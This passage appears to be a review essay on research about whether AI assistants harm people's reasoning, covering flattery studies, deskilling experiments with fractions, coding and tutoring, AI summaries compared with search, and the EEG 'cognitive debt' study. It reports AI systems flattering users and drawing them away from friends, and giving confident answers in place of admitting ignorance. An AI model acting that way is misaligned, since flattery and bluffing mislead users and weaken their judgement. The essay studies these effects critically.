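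The subject of the advice may matter most. An assistant can work out someone's tax bill or explain how to weigh two conflicting reports, which is useful even if it also flatters them. It has almost no information about a family quarrel beyond the user's account, so it can offer little besides an opinion. If so, AI advice should help more with economic decisions than with personal ones.

One finding by Conlon and Schwardmann counts against this: they saw no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer. However, their moral decisions were about things like sharing a few dollars with a stranger or putting a price on a carbon offset, and few people's self-image depends on those. The researchers accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

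The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributes. A more informative experiment would have people recall a real quarrel and then discuss it with an ordinary assistant, a friend or nobody. Researchers could ask them a month later whether they had made up with the other person.

### Three weeks of personal conversations

These conversations were all short, and people may be affected differently when they repeatedly take problems to the same flattering source. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks in the largest of five main studies (3,075 participants in total). Those using AI had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no AI and completed surveys only at the beginning and end. The topics were ones where approval could be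 harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers had to add a second step to remove approving language from the neutral version's replies.

Two of the shorter studies suggest why a flattering AI might compete with friends. People said they valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In live conversations, the flattering AI gave people more of this support and validation than the neutral one, but not noticeably more useful information.

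By the end of the three weeks, users of the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral AI. Users of the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. These effects are small. A randomly chosen user of the flattering AI would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral AI about 56% of the time.

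Where people wanted to take their problems changed early and stayed changed. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only people's feeling that the AI understood them grew over the three weeks. The study therefore gives limited support to the idea that harm accumulates with every conversation, though three weeks may be too short to tell. Because the main results compare flattering AI with neutral AI, they can't show on their own whether flattery made people less satisfied than they would have been without any AI.

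### Whether displacing friends is a new harm

Even if flattering AI draws people away from friends, that isn't obviously an epistemic harm. It would be one if people stopped hearing objections that their friends would have made, but dissatisfaction with one's friends isn't itself a false belief. Compared with neutral AI, the flattering AI didn't make people significantly more certain of their views or reduce their intellectual humility.

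The consequences of following AI advice could be serious. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of these, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The figures don't show how many also asked a friend, or whether the decisions were bad.

The process that Ibrahim and colleagues describe doesn't seem to require an AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, and flattery cut this difference to 0.13. People with a smaller difference were less satisfied with their social lives. Once the researchers controlled for the difference, flattery had no significant remaining effect on satisfaction. An unusually sympathetic new friend, a new partner or a good therapist might make old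 friends seem less understanding in the same way.

A new friend has problems too, and expects some sympathy in return. A therapist doesn't, but usually charges and is available for only an hour a week. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that AI gives people the experience of being understood without the usual time, risk and effort. Displacement by AI would then be distinctive because AI combines sympathy, constant availability and freedom from any duty to reciprocate, which one person rarely offers together. The argument is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it had no fifth group that spent the same twelve sessions with a person instructed to agree with them.

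The loss is also smaller for people who have no one else to confide in. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, found that those who valued agreeable AI often lacked comparable human support. For one participant, the alternative to AI was a search for affirmation about being a trans man, rather than a talk with a wise and honest friend. The participant said this search could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic within the LGBTQ community". Another participant objected that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear".

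### How much flattery people want

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which. The flattering AI was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

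Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the opposite. Their participants rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. But the ordinary chatbot was already flattering, so the study compared some flattery with a lot of it. Both results make sense if people like flattery up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), people rated replies with five degrees of validation, and their trust in the AI and belief in its competence rose with validation at first and then fell.

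People may also want different things for different tasks. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were keener to consult AI about complicated decisions and those with a correct answer, and less keen about moral ones. Someone who wants the right answer to a tax question has little use for praise, but someone describing a painful quarrel may want sympathy more than advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces aren't pushing companies towards ever more flattering models. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that letting users choose an AI's style is unlikely to solve the problem, because so many users choose flattery. Both could be right, since competition may keep flattery close to the level people enjoy, which isn't necessarily the level at which they judge their own conduct best.

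## Reasoning after AI help compared with working unaided

Besides flattering people, an assistant can harm their reasoning by doing their thinking for them, so that they do worse when they have to think for themselves. Researchers usually test for this by letting people practice with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with a control group that practiced unaided. They can't tell from this comparison whether the harm is distinctive to AI, because no group has human helpers. The comparison can still offer a clue, because some kinds of AI help may do more harm than others, and people give those kinds of help too.

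### Fractions with GPT-5, then without it

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 of 15 fraction problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer. The instructions had said the AI would be missing for some problems, but not which ones, and the researchers removed it for the last three. The other group had no AI. People could skip any problem, and since their pay didn't depend on their answers, Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up.

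The second experiment used fractions again and the third used reading comprehension. These are the results for the last three problems in each:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
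| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with GPT-5 could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the other group. If none of the people removed would have solved a single test problem, including them would bring the averages to about 55% with AI and 54% without. That assumption is probably too extreme, since some of them may only have failed the attention check.

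Liu and colleagues designed their second experiment to avoid this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none. This time, each group lost roughly 12% of its people. The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and was removed at the same time as GPT-5. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or about one more unsolved problem for every five or six people. It is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was much the same (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems could easily have been due to chance.

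In the third experiment, people read pairs of short texts and answered questions such as how one text's author would respond to the other text. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. On those three, people who had used GPT-5 scored 13 points lower and skipped significantly more questions. The effect on accuracy therefore appeared in both the reading and fractions tasks, but the effect on persistence is clearer for reading.

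### Lost ability or missed practice

The people who had used GPT-5 more likely missed out on practice than forgot how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. By the time of the test, people working alone had tried eleven similar problems, one of them identical to a test problem, while those who had asked GPT-5 for the answers had practiced much less.

In the second experiment, people who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the three easy problems at the start, while the group without AI stayed level. This drop may not reflect a loss of ability. Each easy problem took one step, while two of the three test problems took more, so people whose ability hadn't changed should also have scored lower. The group without AI probably stayed level because practice made up for the harder problems.

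Missing practice on a skill is still harmful, especially for a child who needs fractions to learn algebra. But this harm is different from losing a skill, and any helper can cause it, including a parent who does a child's homework.

Missed practice explains skipped questions less well, because people can still try a question they expect to get wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, making ordinary work feel slow. And people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage alone. Human help could have both effects, but few people can supply correct answers within seconds for as long as someone wants. If the first explanation is right, AI should reduce persistence more than most human helpers do, which would be a difference in degree.

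The experiments didn't vary how fast GPT-5 answered, so they can't test that explanation. People may also have been annoyed at losing a tool that had been doing the work, which would be less worrying. All the tests came right after people lost access to the AI, and nobody knows whether the effects last until the next day or build up over months of use.

### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used GPT-5:

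| Main use of GPT-5 | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (comparison group) | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had never had AI, and the decline was concentrated among people who asked for answers. This difference matters more than the overall gap for judging whether the harm is distinctive to AI. The people who asked for hints should have done worse too if talking to an AI were itself bad for reasoning. If the harm instead comes from receiving finished answers, a classmate who lets others copy could also cause it.

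However, people chose how to use GPT-5. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the group without access. Neither group used AI, so AI can't explain the difference. Those who ignored it were presumably better at fractions or keener to do them, even though scores on the three easy problems at the start hadn't differed significantly. Likewise, people who asked for answers may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

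Access to GPT-5 was assigned at random, so about 12% of the comparison group should have been people who would have ignored it. If they solved 89%, as the people who ignored GPT-5 did, the rest of the comparison group solved about 75%. People who used GPT-5 solved about 68%, so by this rough estimate, using it lowered their scores by around 7 percentage points on average.

Two different explanations would produce this average drop and exactly the results in the table. Perhaps hints did no harm, and getting answers lowered people's solve rate by about 10 points. Or perhaps both uses lowered it by 7 points, and people who asked for hints would have solved 83% of the problems without AI, compared with 72% for people who asked for answers. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get answers or hints.

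### A tutor that holds back

An experiment in a Turkish high school came close to doing that. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty maths classes. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, while others also had one of two versions of GPT-4. The first worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The second had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes.

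| Approximate average score | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had used only books, a difference of about 5 points out of 100. Students who had used the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as the books-only group, but their exam scores were not significantly different. Because whole classes got one version or the other, students' preferences can't explain the difference between the two AI groups.

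The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld. Ordinary GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answers to the practice problems, whereas the tutor already had the solutions. Wrong answers could have caused some of the harm, so the researchers checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. GPT-4's reasoning errors made no significant difference to the exam loss, and its arithmetic errors made at most a small one. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were harmed mainly by using GPT-4 as a "crutch".

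Students who used ordinary GPT-4 didn't realize they had learned less than others, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Such misjudgment is also an epistemic harm, and it affected even the students whose exam scores didn't suffer. A good human tutor might produce the same illusion, because students can easily follow an explanation and still find it hard to tell whether they could repeat it.

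### Learning from errors

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* suggests that people learn less when AI handles their errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks using Trio, a software library they had never used, and then take a quiz without help. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. On average, they were not significantly faster than the others, and they scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

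The researchers watched recordings of people's screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people had it write the code, relied on it more and more, or repeatedly asked it to fix or check things, and their average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations, with or without code, and the averages ranged from 65% to 86%. The four people who kept bringing the assistant their errors scored lowest, below those who had it write everything, and also took the longest.

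This fits the pattern in the other experiments, but the groups had only two to seven members, and participants again chose their own approach. All were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn. A senior colleague who fixed every bug would deprive a junior programmer of the same experience.

In the first of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25% in the next trial, so the main study recorded participants' screens, which avoided the problem. In experiments that only ask people not to use AI, some of the "unaided" group may use it anyway. If they do so during practice, the experiment will understate the harm.

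### Making people ask for the answer

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 British adults practise on ten fraction problems, then tested them on six problems without help. Some practised with an AI assistant that offered only guidance unless they explicitly asked for the full answer. This group solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who practised without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

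The researchers think their assistant did less harm than GPT-5 did in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues because fewer people used it for answers. Fewer than 40% ever asked for one, while 61% of the AI group in that study said that getting answers was their main use. People using the newer assistant also knew in advance that they would be tested without help, which may have encouraged them to practise properly. But the two studies don't really conflict. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the newer assistant's effect between an 11-point loss and a 5-point gain, and the 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found is well within that range.

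Other groups in the experiment got extra features with the assistant. One was a short note after each problem that described how the person had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. The other was a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

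The notes roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer. They also raised test scores, but the effect was barely significant, even on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. People averaged 67% with the notes alone and 64% with both notes and points, about the same as people without AI. The points made people consult the assistant less often overall but did not improve their test scores, and people who had only the points averaged 58%.

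Because people were randomly assigned to see the notes, this is better evidence than the other studies, where people chose their own groups. Reducing requests for answers seems to help, while merely reducing AI use doesn't. This isn't proof, because the notes may also have prompted people to think harder about the problems themselves. A teacher could do much the same thing without software by telling a pupil, "I solved that one for you, so you haven't practised it yet."

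*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deducting points for help more directly. In its logic puzzles, 124 people had to put six objects in the right order, earning one point per solved puzzle. During the middle part of the session, some people could click a button labelled as AI help, which revealed one object's correct position but deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Others had no help. Everyone then solved more puzzles alone.

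People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, an average of 6.7 times compared with 3.3 when it was expensive. In the final part, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help and 87 for the group with expensive help. The cheap-help group also improved less on a combined measure of speed and accuracy than the group without help. Neither this difference nor the difference in requests was statistically significant.

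People who spent more of the middle part working alone before asking for help tended to improve more, but how often they asked made no difference. Wu and colleagues note that this is only an association.

The help in this experiment came from a button that always revealed a correct position, not from an AI, and a person with an answer sheet could have given the same help. If the weak effects are real, they come from easily available help in general. AI would then be worse than other sources mainly because people can get its answers for little money and with little embarrassment, so they have little reason to try on their own first.

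### The mentor

Liu and colleagues contrast AI assistants with a good mentor whose student asks for help with one coding problem after another. The mentor eventually realises that the student is learning to depend on help rather than to code, and talks to the student about the value of persisting. The experiments didn't test this contrast, which is the closest the paper comes to claiming that the harm is distinctive to AI.

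The argument compares human helpers at their best with an assistant set up to give solutions. Plenty of human help is worse than the mentor's. Parents finish school projects, friends share their homework, and a busy manager may find it quicker to do a task than to explain it. Assistants can also withhold solutions, as those in the Turkish school and the study by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues did. How a helper behaves seems to matter more than whether it is human. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which the gains from maths help written by ChatGPT didn't differ significantly from the gains from help written by human tutors.

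The mentor argument is stronger as a claim about how many answers people get, because an assistant keeps answering after a friend would lose patience. Developers can build tutors that withhold answers, but a student who wants the answer can open another chatbot.

### 52 studies out of 1,686

*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, describes a Stanford University group's review of research into AI in schools. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers the group considered could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently. This finding agrees with the contrast between answers and hints and comes from a wider set of studies.

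The number of such studies is growing quickly, from 20 in the March edition of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) to 52 in the November edition. But only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and the reviewers warn against generalising the results to American schools as a whole.

Averaging many studies in a meta-analysis doesn't necessarily give a better answer. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reported on an audit that found serious flaws in the meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had favourable results. One reason for caution is that such results can depend on when students take the test. The March edition of the Stanford review found that gains with AI can weaken or disappear once students have to work without it. If Bastani and colleagues had stopped after the practice problems, ordinary GPT-4 would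 have looked like a great success.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

AI help can also affect people's judgement while they are using it. Marcoccia and colleagues studied people's willingness to say "I don't know" by asking them about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. In the first of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%.

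Financial incentives helped a little. In one version, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and a reminder appeared beside every question. Those with AI then declined 8% of the questions, still far fewer than the 41% declined by those without it. Based on the published averages, people without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, while people with it lost about 36 cents.

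When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the false advice must have led some of them to drop an answer they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. But that figure comes from situations where people already have their own estimate. Many of those asked about the turtle would have had no opinion, and they might have accepted a stranger's answer as readily as the AI's.

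The stranger might not have offered an answer, though. Most people would say they had no idea what colour the turtle was, while the model answered almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that users may pick up a language model's failure to suspend judgement. If so, AI advice does more damage than human advice to the extent that assistants admit ignorance less often than people do. That would be a difference in degree, since people bluff too, and better training could reduce it. The experiments didn't include an assistant that sometimes said it didn't know, so we can't tell from them whether its users would have become more willing to admit ignorance themselves.

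## Reasoning after AI help compared with search engines and human experts

A student who can't use ChatGPT will often turn to Google, a textbook or a teacher rather than work alone. Several experiments compare AI with one or more of these sources.

### An essay revised with ChatGPT or a teacher

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, compared AI and a human expert directly. In the summer of 2023, 117 university students, none of them native English speakers, spent two hours reading about AI and two teaching methods and writing a short essay in English on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it in one of four randomly assigned groups. One group had a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, which was given the student's essay, the reading and the marking criteria, and told to give advice rather than write the essay. Another group could chat online with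 an experienced teacher of academic writing who could see their essays. A third had tools that checked things like grammar, style and originality, and a fourth had no extra help.

Students took a test on AI in education before and after the task. Afterwards they also took a "transfer" test on AI in healthcare, which measured whether they could apply what they had learned to a new subject.

| Average result | ChatGPT | Human expert | Writing tools | No extra help |
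|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay before revision, out of 25 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Improvement after revision | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gain on the knowledge test, in percentage points | 19 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Transfer test | 78.2% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 78.5% |

The ChatGPT group improved its essays significantly more than every other group, but the groups didn't differ significantly in knowledge gain or transfer.

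The ChatGPT group's lead in essay improvement is partly due to its having the lowest starting scores. It finished at 17.1, compared with 16.4 for the expert's students, so about two thirds of its extra improvement over them comes from starting lower. Fan and colleagues also noticed some students pasting in sentences that ChatGPT had written, and suspect that others got it to produce finished text despite its instructions, so the improved essays are weak evidence that the students became better writers.

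The transfer scores are almost identical, but too few students have them (34 in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the expert's group) to show that AI and human help are equally good or bad for learning. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that ChatGPT could have left students anywhere from 10 points worse off to 12 points better off than the expert did. The study could easily have missed a gap of 6 points, the size of the loss in the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues would have needed about 160 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

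The tests were also poorly suited to detecting harm. All the students had read the same material for up to two hours before any group got help, so they had probably already learned much of what the tests covered. The tests were about AI, but the help was with revising an essay. If ChatGPT weakened anything, it was more likely students' ability to judge and improve their own writing, and the natural way to check that would have been to have them revise a second essay alone.

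The comparison with human help relies on one teacher, whose students improved their essays no more than students without extra help. Perhaps an hour of online chat was too short for a good teacher to make a difference, or perhaps the teacher improved things the marking criteria didn't cover. It would be rash to generalise from this result to human experts.

Fan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that hardly any studies had compared learners working with different kinds of helper in as much detail as theirs. The earlier comparisons they cite had mixed results. In one, students learned about as much from a chatbot as from a human tutor, while in another, students who used ChatGPT scored higher on electromagnetism than students taught by human tutors.

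### What the clicks showed

Fan and colleagues' paper is best known for the phrase in its title, "metacognitive laziness." Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when a writer plans an essay or checks whether it answers the question. They use the phrase to describe how people depend on AI to do this thinking and connect it less well to the task.

They inferred it from records of students' page views, clicks and keystrokes, which software sorted into activities. Rereading the instructions, for example, counted as orientation, and leaving the essay to check the marking criteria and then returning could count as evaluation. They then calculated how often each activity followed each of the others. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between their essay and the chatbot. Students with the expert moved more often between their essay and the reading, and between orientation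 and evaluation.

The students did work differently, but the records don't establish that the difference was laziness. ChatGPT already had the marking criteria, so a student could ask whether her essay met them without opening the criteria page. The software classified all conversations with ChatGPT or the expert as "other", so it would have missed this kind of evaluation. It counted use of the writing tools as evaluation, which may be why only the group with those tools evaluated significantly more than students without help. The ChatGPT group also returned to the instructions and criteria more often than students without help, which does not suggest laziness.

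The comparison between ChatGPT and the expert is fairer, since the software treated both kinds of conversation alike. But Fan and colleagues highlighted any difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often one activity followed another, and did not report testing whether such differences could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the study had no targeted measure of metacognitive laziness.

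The study suggests only that AI may "potentially trigger" laziness, and its students had used ChatGPT for at most an hour. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) nevertheless cites it as indicating that "frequent use" of generative AI can foster laziness.

### How much a tutor should tell

Research on how much help to give students predates today's chatbots. In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007), Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven discussed software that follows a student's steps through a problem and offers hints. They called the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Explaining everything saves students time and frustration but leaves them little to work out, while explaining nothing may leave them stuck or practising mistakes. Koedinger and Aleven thought researchers were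 still far from being able to say in general when a tutor should help.

The hints in these programs typically became more specific until the last one more or less gave the answer, and some students clicked straight through to it. The people who typed "answer?" into GPT-5 did much the same thing. Copying answers from a machine is therefore an old problem that also arose with programs that couldn't hold a conversation.

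Finished answers can also help people learn. In research on tutoring, beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from trying to solve the same problems themselves, but this advantage tends to shrink or reverse as they become more skilled. A full solution from an AI assistant might therefore help a beginner who studies it and harm a more advanced student who copies it.

Human tutors have to make the same choice, but they can often see whether a pupil is confused or bored. A general-purpose assistant usually leaves the choice to the user, who may only want to finish the work.

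### Advice for a friend's vegetable garden

Most people who ask an assistant a question have no teacher on hand, so a search engine is a more realistic alternative. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reported seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, people spent as long as they liked learning about a topic from either a language model or ordinary Google results, then wrote advice for a friend.

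*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a series of experiments, the first of which had 1,104 participants and concerned planting a vegetable garden. Across the experiments, people who used language models spent less time learning than those who used web search, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Their advice was also shorter and more like what others wrote. Readers who did not know which tool each writer had used found the language model users' advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

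Melumad and Yun also tested whether the difference arose because Google exposes people to more varied information. They gave 1,979 people the same information after a single query, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary in the style of ChatGPT. The people who read the summary still wrote poorer advice. In a third experiment everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary links and others saw its AI Overview, a summary that Google generates from its results. Those who saw the AI Overview also wrote poorer advice.

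*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot supplied live web links alongside its answers. Once people had the chatbot's summary, they had little motivation to open the links, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who had used ordinary Google.

These experiments are large and their results are consistent, but they measure knowledge mainly through participants' own reports and the advice they wrote. Someone may know a lot about tomatoes and still write a short answer. Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people who had put little effort into learning had little reason to put more into writing. Later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered more to participants, which makes indifference a less likely explanation.

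The time people saved also matters. Someone who reads an AI summary for two minutes may learn less about gardening than someone who spends ten minutes on websites, but has eight minutes left for something else. That trade-off suits a person who wants to know when to plant carrots, but not one who wants to become a gardener.

### AI or ready-made summaries

Melumad and Yun attribute the shallower knowledge to "an inherent feature of LLMs", which is that they present summaries instead of links. But encyclopaedias, textbooks, newspaper explainers and doctors also summarise, so summarising is not unique to LLMs.

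The experiment that held the facts constant is the best evidence that AI isn't essential to the effect. If the same information leads to poorer advice when people read it as a summary, the summary seems to be responsible, and an encyclopaedia editor could have written the same one. To show that AI makes matters worse, researchers would need another group who read a human-written summary. It would have to be about as long as the AI's and address the question as closely, since either difference could affect how much people learn.

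The experiment that found no significant difference between maths help from ChatGPT and from human tutors came fairly close to this comparison, but hints on a maths problem serve a different purpose from a summary that replaces an afternoon's reading.

*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with the web and with books, which, like ChatGPT, provide ready-made syntheses. Over three days, 92 university students in South Korea studied three topics, including the solar system and databases, using a different source each day. After studying for up to 40 minutes, they drew a map of the concepts they had learned and the links between them, then took a nine-question test, which they repeated two weeks later.

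Students drew an average of 24 concepts and 33 links after using ChatGPT, compared with 19 and 26 after using a book. They also scored significantly higher on the first test after using ChatGPT or the web than after using a book. Two weeks later, scores were still higher for ChatGPT than for books, but the gap had narrowed. Yang, Shin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was less effective than books for long-term retention. That is a harsh description, because students who learn more also have more to forget.

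The study may have favoured ChatGPT, because a GPT model wrote the test questions and their wording could have resembled ChatGPT's explanations. Students also had to write down each question they wanted to answer, look for the answer and submit it in a note before going on. This routine may have made them do some of the thinking that people skip when they read a summary casually. If so, the study suggests that the harm can be avoided, but not that people avoid it in ordinary use. Educators would probably not have predicted the result. When the researchers asked 75 of them which of the three sources was best, 39 chose books and nine chose chatbots.

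Some other comparisons with search fit the idea that summaries reduce depth. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found that students researching a scientific question with a language model put in less mental effort but went into less depth than students using a search engine. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), people whose academic searches were steered by AI covered more concepts in their written summaries, while a comparison group made more connections between concepts. But the students in South Korea drew more concepts and more links with ChatGPT than with books, so gaining breadth with AI doesn't always mean losing depth.

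An assistant could still do more harm than an encyclopaedia, even if both work in the same way. A reader with a question about her clay garden has to pick out what applies to her from an encyclopaedia article on soil, and perhaps combine it with an article on drainage. An assistant can do all of that for her. Good human experts can too, but few people have one available for every question. This difference in degree is plausible, but the experiments with search engines can't measure it because, of these sources, search engines leave the most work to the reader.

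### One-sided questions

The worry with controversial subjects is that people will use AI to look for support for what they already think. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao had people look up contested political issues with either a conventional search engine or a conversational one based on a language model. People asked the conversational system more one-sided questions. The bias grew when the researchers gave the system opinions that matched the user's.

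People may have revealed more of their views to the chatbot simply because they wrote to it in full sentences. The question "Why should the government cancel student loans?" implies a view that a reply can agree with, while the search term "student loans" does not.

Later work suggests that one-sided searching isn't specific to chatbots. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky, 2025) found that people's search terms tended to reflect their existing beliefs on both Google and AI systems. When the researchers broadened the results, people changed their beliefs more. On this account, the bias starts with the user, and both kinds of system preserve it by answering too narrowly.

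One-sided questions also don't have to lead to one-sided beliefs. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to research one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research.

| Result | Chatbot | Search engine |
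|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning, out of 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| People whose attitude grew stronger | 16% | 18% |
| Time spent with the tool | 8.0 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

None of the learning differences was significant, although the researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures. Attitudes changed in much the same way with either tool. Based on the published figures, the chatbot's effect on new arguments was probably between a loss of 0.4 and a gain of 0.8, so the study rules out a big loss but not a small one.

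The result seems to conflict with the gardening experiments. Language model users spent less time learning than search users in those experiments and more time in this one, which may explain part of the difference. If shallow knowledge comes from making less effort, it should disappear when chatbot users spend as much time as anyone else. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in their topics and measures. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot's long replies may have taken longer to read. They also accept that people may have had little to learn about such familiar debates.

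### Brain activity during essay writing

The most widely publicised comparison with a search engine is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. They used electroencephalography (EEG) to record brain activity through scalp sensors while 54 people wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third had no tools. After three sessions, some participants returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

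The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different regions is related. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), this group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called the result "cognitive debt".

People who let ChatGPT compose their sentences do less composing themselves, so their brain activity should differ. Weaker connectivity during the task is therefore not evidence of poor reasoning, let alone brain damage. People may also remember less of what they didn't compose, even when a human wrote it, as when a politician can't quote a speech that an aide wrote. The study had no group whose essays came from a human ghostwriter, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT affects memory any differently.

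The fourth session is more relevant to lasting harm, but only 18 people took part, some switching from ChatGPT to writing unaided and the rest switching the other way. The former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the other group had already practised this for three sessions. Any difference between them could therefore come from missed practice, as in the experiments with fractions, rather than from harm from ChatGPT.

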